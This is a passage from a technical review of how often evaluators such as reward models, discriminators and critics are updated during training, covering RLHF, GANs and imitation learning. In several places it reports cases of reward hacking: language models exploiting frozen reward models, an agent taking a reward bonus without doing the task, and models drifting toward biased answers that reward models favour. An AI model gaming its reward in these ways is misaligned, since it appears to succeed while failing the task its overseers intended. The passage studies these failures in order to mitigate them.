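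Su, Han and colleagues suggest three reasons why their failure came so early. The generator can move the reward through small changes to a continuous representation, whereas a language model has to change whole words. There is no decoder between the generator and the reward model, and the gradient passes through only one generation step. An extra loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the damage. With this loss, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with real movement fell from 68% to 28%. These figures are approximate because the published tables disagree about this frozen setup at step 500.

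The language models trained by Chi and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues receive only a score for each answer. Both teams use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. When a frozen reward model gives every answer nearly 1.0, differences of a thousandth still produce full-sized updates. This may partly explain why optimisation did not slow down once the reward was close to its maximum.

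In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training against a frozen reward model sharply lowered both models' average scores on five mathematics tests. The larger model's average fell from 54.9% to a reported 38.9%, though the five listed scores average only 29.2%. The smaller model's fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. Training with an updated reward model instead raised the averages to 58.0% and 42.7%.

Most of the improvement over the starting models, however, did not require a learned evaluator. Training directly on the rule-based checker gave 57.5% and 42.2%, about half a point less in each case. Updating the reward model therefore prevented a collapse, but the results give little evidence that a learned reward model is worth using on problems with checkable answers.

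It is also unclear how the updates prevented the collapse. The wrong solutions in the reward model's training pairs are altered versions of correct ones, so the pairs were not designed to include the outputs that fooled the frozen model. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not make it more accurate in general. The average reward during training stayed near 0.5. The pairs may have taught the reward model to rely more on the final answer and less on features the language model could imitate, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

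Chi and colleagues' updated run also shows some drift. On the main test set, their five students wrote answers 11% to 36% longer than before distillation, although the teacher's answers were about as long as the students' original ones. Chi and colleagues also chose the final version of each student partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. This precaution is sensible, but it means the reported scores come from versions already screened for length. The extra length doesn't prove exploitation, because longer answers can be better and human judges preferred these students to the originals.

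Updating the evaluator during training also gave better results in two other comparisons. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier that checks a language model's answers lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the verifier's error rate rose as the language model improved. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports faster training and better results on a separate test when the reward model adapts to the language model's current answers during PPO.

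Like the comparison by Chi and colleagues, the others test only a frozen evaluator against a frequently updated one, so none of them shows whether refitting the evaluator every 10 or every 100 steps would have been enough.

### Where the corrections come from

Updating the evaluator can correct its errors only if a source outside the evaluator and learner supplies reliable labels for the learner's current outputs. Chi and colleagues always label the teacher's answer as better, and Hong and colleagues use a checker. The Game24 critic trains on whether the solutions succeeded.

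*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a case without such a source. The environment's reward includes a bonus that the agent can collect without doing the task. A reward model that kept training on this reward would learn to value the bonus, so the baseline has to freeze the model after an initial period. Freezing works only where the early data already capture the true reward. Staleness protects the evaluator in this setting because newer data are more corrupt.

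Updating the reward model can fail even with good labels. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), plain online updates drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the language model ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two networks can also settle on a shared mistake if they only adapt to each other.

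### Experiments that vary the lag

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, come closer to varying the lag itself. They train a language model with 9 billion weights on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers. A larger reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulates the human raters. Three of their schedules differ in how often the reward model catches up:

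- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the answers, the reward model trains on the choices, and the language model then trains against it.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 choices, the reward model and the language model both train again from their initial weights on all the choices so far, and the improved language model writes the next answers.
- **Online.** Every batch updates the reward model and then the language model.

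With 200,000 choices, the periodic schedule refits the reward model about eight times and the online schedule updates it about 3,000 times. Both do much better than the offline schedule. Asghari and colleagues say that periodic retraining helps more as the period shrinks, but they report results for only one period.

The online version also trains on the answers that the reward model rates highest and lowest out of sixteen, whereas the offline version trains on randomly sampled pairs. The offline version keeps whichever saved model scores best on test prompts, which hides some of the decline a frozen reward model causes. The headline result, that fewer than 20,000 choices match 200,000 offline ones, comes from a fourth method that also selects which pairs to show the raters. The comparison therefore supports shorter lags but doesn't measure how much of the gain is due to them.

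Under the online schedule, performance rose and then dropped sharply, even though the reward model was updated at every batch. A lower learning rate only delayed the drop. Asghari and colleagues fixed it by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. The original signal is the predicted probability that one answer beats the other, minus one half. Each pair appears in both orders, so the signals cancel, and the model is pushed away from one answer as strongly as towards the other. Pushing away from an answer lowers its probability without determining which answers gain, so some of the probability probably went to poor ones, which an up-to-date evaluator does not prevent.

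*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) varies the number of retraining rounds, again using a gold-standard reward model in place of people. The gap between the learned score and the true one shrinks over successive rounds, but the improvement levels off after about three and the gap never closes. Each round brings the reward model's training data closer to what the current language model produces, but the language model then changes again.

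One update per step still leaves a lag of one step. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* measures its size for the method of Chi and colleagues by testing the discriminator on the student's newest answers just before each update. Over 748 updates in one run, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. At those points it usually scored the student's answers higher than the teacher's, so its scores briefly pushed the student in the wrong direction. Because the measurement depends on both the student and the discriminator, it can't separate a bad discriminator update from a sudden change in the student.

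Chi and colleagues' warm-up experiment tests a different kind of lag, in which the discriminator starts out behind. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test when only the student was warmed up, and 50.8 when the discriminator was warmed up too. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave 49.2. Updating the discriminator at every step for two epochs did not make up for its poor start.

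These measurements suggest setting the schedule by the evaluator's accuracy on current outputs. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* does this by tracking the chance that the critic ranks a random success above a random failure, and giving the critic extra steps when that chance falls below 90%. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead uses an accuracy threshold to keep a language-model discriminator from becoming too strong, updating it only when its accuracy on the latest batch drops below the threshold.

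### Discriminator updates in imitation learning

Researchers have varied the lag most directly in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its score is the agent's reward. The agent usually takes several training steps between discriminator updates, so the interval is an explicit setting.

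*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) compares four schedules on two simulated tasks, a walking robot and a ball-and-cup game, with five demonstrations and three runs per setting:

| Policy updates per round | Discriminator updates per round | Policy updates per discriminator update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The agent needed more experience as the number of policy updates per discriminator update increased. Too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance, although agents trained with less frequent updates could still eventually reach the expert's level. According to the paper, optimising either network too much also increases the experience needed.

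The eventual recovery is an important difference from the frozen experiments. A discriminator that updates once per thousand policy steps is very stale by the standards of Chi and colleagues, but it keeps returning to correct labels. In the length example, long intervals made the swings grow without limit. A simulated robot's body limits how far its behavior can diverge, which may be why the lag here mostly made training take longer.

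*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) varies the interval between discriminator updates in a harder setting, where the agent trains in an environment that behaves differently from the one where it will be used. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the intervals were 10, 50, 500 and 1,000 training steps. Shorter intervals gave better results down to 50 steps, but going from 50 to 10 brought no further gain. On Reacher, a robot arm, the intervals ranged from 50 to 2,000 steps.

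The Reacher result is unclear. The paper states that more frequent updates were better in all three environments, but lists 1,000 steps as the best interval for Reacher. Either way, the results on the other two tasks suggest that below some interval, extra discriminator updates don't help. This is what one would expect from the length example when the learner is slow, since a refit helps only once the learner has moved far enough to make the old fit wrong.

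*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) seems to conflict with these findings, because it recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator. But it also recommends a discriminator about twice the size of the policy network, with a large learning rate that falls slowly, so that it can adapt to the policy's changing behaviour. A large network that takes big steps can keep up with fewer updates, so the update ratio can be misleading, as nominal rates were in the GAN experiments of Heusel and colleagues. A ratio of three to one in the policy's favour is also small next to the ratios of 100 and 1,000 that slowed learning in the 2024 experiments.

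## When slowing or averaging the evaluator helps

An evaluator that updates after every learner step trains mostly on the learner's current outputs. It can lose what it learned from earlier outputs, pick up new errors each time it retrains, and pass its random errors directly to the learner. Researchers have countered these problems by keeping old training data, averaging an evaluator with its past versions, and averaging several separately trained evaluators. The first two methods introduce lag. Averaging separately trained evaluators adds none, because they can all be equally up to date.

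### Forgetting in the discriminator

A discriminator's best response, p_data/(p_data + p_g), is undefined for an image that appears in neither the data nor the generator's current output, because both densities are zero. The discriminator isn't trained on such images, so its scores for them can drift. If a generator produces a visible flaw and then learns to avoid it, images with that flaw are no longer in the discriminator's training examples, and the generator may later bring the flaw back and get a high score for it.

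In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network, called a refiner, to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs without changing the direction of gaze. A discriminator compared the refined pictures with 214,000 real photographs. The researchers warned that if the discriminator sees only the latest refined pictures, the refiner may bring back artefacts "that the discriminator has forgotten about".

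Their remedy is a buffer of past refined images. Each discriminator update takes half of its refined images from the current refiner and half from the buffer, then replaces half a batch of randomly chosen buffer images with new ones. With a buffer of B images and a batch of b, each update replaces a given stored image with probability b/(2B), so the images' ages are distributed like those of the weights in a Polyak average with τ = b/(2B). If the buffer is 50 times as large as the batch, τ is 0.01 and the mean age is 99 updates. The discriminator's weights stay current, and only part of its training data is old.

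To measure the effect, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a second network to estimate gaze direction from the refined pictures and tested it on real photographs. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on the unrefined pictures gave 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the buffer was worse than no refinement. This is one comparison on one task. The discriminator was also updated less often than the refiner, though the paper gives both 2 and 50 refiner updates per discriminator update.

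A buffer of the generator's earlier pictures can also weaken the cycling between kinds of picture that follows mode collapse. Suppose the generator, trained on the earlier dataset with three equally common kinds, first produced only the first kind and now produces only the second. The table gives the best-response discriminator's output for each kind, with and without the buffer.

| Kind of picture | Current pictures only | Half current, half from the buffer |
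|---|---|---|
| First (produced earlier) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Second (produced now) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Third (never produced) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the buffer, the generator gains only by trying the third kind, whereas without it, returning to the first kind would gain just as much. Once the generator has produced all three kinds, the buffer reduces the gain from switching but doesn't remove it. For example, if the generator now produces only the third kind and the buffer holds the other two in equal parts, the discriminator outputs 0.57, 0.57 and 0.40 for the three kinds, compared with 1, 1 and 0.25 without a buffer.

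The buffer is a disadvantage near the solution. If the generator matches the data exactly but the buffer still holds the three kinds in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best-response outputs are 0.44, 0.51 and 0.56. These push the generator towards overproducing the third kind until the buffer catches up.

In the Dirac-GAN without a gradient penalty, the two networks circle the solution, and a buffer of past samples only delays the discriminator's reaction. The discriminator has a single weight, so it cannot score old and new samples separately. If half of the generated samples come from a long buffer, the circle widens by about 65% in the time the buffer takes to turn over once. A gradient penalty of 0.3 is enough to stop this growth. Memory of past outputs therefore helps only a discriminator with the capacity to use it, and it works best against flaws that never occur in real data.

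### Averaged discriminator predictions

In *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, Tseng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) average a discriminator's scores over time, instead of keeping its old training images, to reduce overfitting. A discriminator with few real images can memorise them, and its scores for real and generated images then move rapidly apart.

Their method keeps two moving averages, called anchors. One, α_R, tracks the discriminator's scores for real images, and the other, α_F, tracks its scores for generated ones. Each new score changes its anchor by 1%. The discriminator's loss then includes a penalty, weighted by λ:

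R = E[(D(x) − α_F)²] + E[(D(G(z)) − α_R)²]

The penalty pulls the scores for real images towards the average for generated images, and the scores for generated images towards the average for real ones, so it opposes the discriminator, which is learning to separate the two. The generator's loss does not change, and its gradient still comes from the current discriminator.

A Wasserstein GAN shows why this can help. If the anchors have settled at α for real images and −α for generated ones, the score that minimises the discriminator's loss for an image x is

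D*(x) = (1/(2λ) − α) · (p_data(x) − p_g(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

When real and generated images do not overlap, the fraction is 1 or −1. The anchors then settle at α = 1/(4λ), and at λ = 0.3 the scores stop at 0.83 and −0.83 instead of growing without limit. Tseng and colleagues prove that, with a single anchor, the generator minimises the LeCam divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the two distributions.

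They tested the method on BigGAN, a large image GAN, and applied the two halves of the penalty separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives FID, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Penalty applied to | Full dataset | 20% of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.74 | 21.86 |
| Scores for real images | 8.73 | 20.47 |
| Scores for generated images | 8.79 | 18.18 |
| Both | 8.31 | 15.27 |

With only 10% of the dataset, the full penalty lowered FID from 48.08 to 35.23. Penalty weights λ above 0.5 made the results worse. The penalty helps less than data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. On a face dataset cut to 1,000 images, the penalty lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 72.07 to 63.16, adaptive augmentation lowered it to 23.27, and the two together lowered it to 21.70.

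These results show that limiting the discriminator's confidence helps, especially when data are scarce, but they are not evidence that lag helps, because Tseng and colleagues did not compare their moving averages with fixed constants. They say they use averaging to reduce the variation between batches, and their proof assumes that the anchor has stopped moving and so no longer lags. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) still uses the penalty in its BigGAN experiments and also explains it as a limit on very confident predictions.

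### What to carry over between rounds of retraining

Researchers training reward models face the same question about old data. Each time they collect new comparisons from a changed language model, they must decide how much of the earlier rounds to keep. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares options for what to carry over between rounds, and finds that gains level off after about three rounds.

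The experiment trains a language model with 410 million weights against reward models with 70 million. Each of the four rounds has three steps:

1. The latest language model writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold-standard reward model with 7 billion weights picks the better answer in each pair.
2. A new reward model trains on some or all of the comparisons collected so far.
3. The language model trains against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

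Training each reward model on all comparisons so far gave the best results, particularly when the language model had moved a moderate distance from its starting point (a KL divergence of 50 to 200). At larger distances, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive for all the retrained versions, including those that used only the newest comparisons.

Most of this advantage comes from having more data. By the fourth round, pooling gives the reward model four times as many comparisons as the newest round alone. A third option sampled from every round but kept the total constant, which tests the value of older data separately from the amount of data. It did only slightly better than using the newest data alone.

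Old data would matter more in a version of the answer-length example where the language model restarts from its original length in every round and trains for 60 updates. Its answers then end up longer than the original length by 0.6 times the reward model's slope, measured in hundreds of words. If the lengths vary widely within each round, the slope fitted to the pooled data is about the average of the slopes fitted to each round separately.

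| Round | Length after training on the newest data only | Length after training on all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.54 |

When each reward model is trained on only the newest data, it corrects the previous round's excess and produces the opposite one. Pooling data across rounds damps the swings, and the length settles at about 0.55, still short of the ideal length of 1 because 60 updates from the original length are not enough to reach it. The experiment showed no such growing swings, which suggests that its rounds were mild enough for fresh data alone to be stable.

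An appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* relates this to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if refitting it to the answers it has encouraged would return the same model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. PPO generally violates the second condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. In the length example, a change in the reward model's slope becomes 1.2 times as large after each round, so the swings grow.

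Carrying over the language model does more damage than leaving out old data. When every round started from the original language model, the gold score improved each time. When each round continued from the previous language model, training exploited the reward model again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then the model's answers had become less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of earlier language models gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the runs with the worst exploitation. The reward model was up to date in all of these runs, and the problem was the state of the language model being trained.

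The last option was to combine the reward models by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. At 70 million weights, neither form of averaging gave a clear gain over the newest reward model alone. At 160 million weights, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close, by the fourth round, to the results of pooling all the data. The older reward models had been trained on answers from earlier language models, so averaging brought in their outdated judgements along with any reduction in noise.

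### Averaging separately trained reward models

Averaging works better when the reward models differ for reasons other than age. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model on one set of comparisons, labeled by another language model instead of human judges. The runs differed in data order, in settings such as the learning rate and, in one version, in the starting checkpoint. Ramé and colleagues then averaged the weights to get a single reward model.

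Averaging the weights of neural networks usually ruins their accuracy. It works for these reward models because they share pretraining, which keeps their fine-tuned weights close enough that a blend is at least as accurate as its parts are on average. The older approach, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, averages the reward models' scores. That requires running every model on every answer, while a weight-averaged reward model takes no more computation than a single one.

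On a summarisation task, a language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a separate preference model. The averaged reward model stayed frozen while the language model trained, so the language model still exploited it eventually. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak of an independent score and delayed its decline. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) similarly finds that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

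A simple formula explains the benefit and its limit. Suppose each of M reward models has errors with variance 1, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then

r + (1 − r)/M

Averaging removes only the part of the error that the models do not share. A learner that chooses the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers gets, on average, an undeserved bonus equal to 1.77 times the typical size of the error:

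| Evaluators | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average | Undeserved bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | – | 1 | 1.77 |
| Ten, trained separately | 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| Ten, with mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.69 |

Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints saved during one reward model's training, but this was less accurate than averaging across separate runs. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate to include, and late ones were too similar to add anything, like the ten models with a correlation of 0.9 in the table. Fujimoto and colleagues had the same problem with critics, because the target network was too similar to the current critic to provide an independent estimate.

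*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case where averaging did not make a reward model safe. It tested the weight-averaging method and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation, InfoRM and RRM, on language models whose biased answers become more common with training. During PPO, the share of biased answers rose with all three reward models, and fastest with the averaged one. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. Averaging does not reduce an error that every reward model shares, because the error has a correlation of 1, and a less noisy score may even make that error easier to optimise for.

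### A slow critic as a regulariser

Hafner's Dreamer algorithms average a critic over time differently from a target network. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains an actor and a critic on sequences of 16 imagined steps. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a planned sequence of easier tasks.

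DreamerV3 keeps a moving average of the critic's weights with a decay factor of 0.98, so their mean age is 49 updates. It computes training targets from the current critic, whereas TD3 computes them from the averaged copy. DreamerV3 instead uses the copy in an added loss term that pulls the critic's predictions towards those of the copy. Hafner and colleagues give the usual reason for a slow copy, that the critic's targets depend on its own predictions.

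The runaway critic with a single weight, which values states at w and 2w, shows how this pull works. With γ = 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 and a pull as strong as the ordinary loss, the update becomes

w ← w + 0.1[(1.98w − w) + (w̄ − w)]

where w̄ is the slow copy. The weight still grows without limit, but at 3.5% per update instead of 9.8%. A target network with the same averaging factor slows the growth to 1.5%, so the pull is the weaker safeguard in this example.

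The pull does not avoid the delay of a target network either, although the targets come from the current critic. If a state's target rises by 1 and stays there, the critic quickly moves about halfway towards it, then covers the rest as the copy catches up. Ignoring the critic's own learning time, the average delay is 50 updates, the same as for a target network with this averaging factor. A weaker pull shortens the delay in proportion but allows faster growth. Unlike a target network, the pull lets part of every change through immediately, which helps most when each target contains many observed or predicted rewards and the critic rarely has to pass information back through many states.

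Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's components one at a time on 14 tasks. They found that the world model's training objective, the rescaling of returns and the way the networks predict rewards and values contributed most. They don't single out the pull towards the slow copy, so its share of the algorithm's success is unknown. Later versions have kept it, including *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which uses it "for stabilizing training and preventing overfitting".

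### The evaluator's outside anchor

One explanation for these mixed results is that evaluators differ in how much of their training signal comes from outside the learner. An evaluator trained on real data or human labels can correct itself and should keep up with the learner, but one trained mainly on its own predictions can reinforce its own errors, so it may need to slow down. The table groups this section's cases by the source of the evaluator's training signal.

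| What the method keeps or averages | Averages over | Anchor outside the learner | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past refined images (Shrivastava and colleagues) | Time | Real photographs | Gaze error of 7.8 degrees instead of 12.2 |
| Discriminator scores (Tseng and colleagues) | Time | Real images, sometimes few | FID of 15.27 instead of 21.86 with 20% of the data |
| Comparisons from all rounds (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*) | Time | Fresh simulated human labels every round | Better than the newest alone, mostly through more data |
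| Reward models from all rounds (the same experiment) | Time | The same labels | None clear with small reward models |
| Reward models from separate runs (Ramé and colleagues) | Models | One fixed set of preference labels from a language model | 79.4% win rate against a single reward model |
| Critic weights (Hafner and colleagues) | Time | Rewards, plus the critic's own predictions | Unknown |

The pattern partly fits. Every method that slows the evaluator's own predictions to stabilise its training, such as a target network or DreamerV3's slow copy, is used with a critic, the evaluator with the weakest anchor. For the well-anchored discriminator and reward models, the clearest gains came from keeping old data rather than an old evaluator.

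Old data are useful in those cases because their labels stay correct. An image that the refiner produced a thousand updates ago is still artificial, and a person's preference between two answers does not depend on which version of the language model wrote them. A critic's old targets, however, become outdated, because they estimate the returns of an earlier actor. DreamerV3 therefore reuses the still-correct rewards in its stored experience but recomputes the predicted values with the current networks before training the critic on them.

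This distinction also explains the case of the agent that could collect a reward bonus without doing the task. The newest labels were the least reliable, so freezing the reward model early kept the better reference.

Two results do not fit this pattern. Slowing the discriminator improved Heusel and colleagues' GAN on celebrity faces, even though real photographs anchored it throughout. A good anchor keeps a discriminator's labels correct, but the discriminator can still become too accurate to give a usable gradient, or memorise a small dataset, as in Tseng and colleagues' experiments. Conversely, CrossQ trains a bootstrapping critic without a target network.

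*Alignment Tampering* provides a third exception. Its reward models gave higher scores to biased answers, and better averaging did not change this. When the anchor itself favours the wrong outputs, an up-to-date evaluator, a lagged one and an average of several will all reward them, and only different labels can correct the problem.
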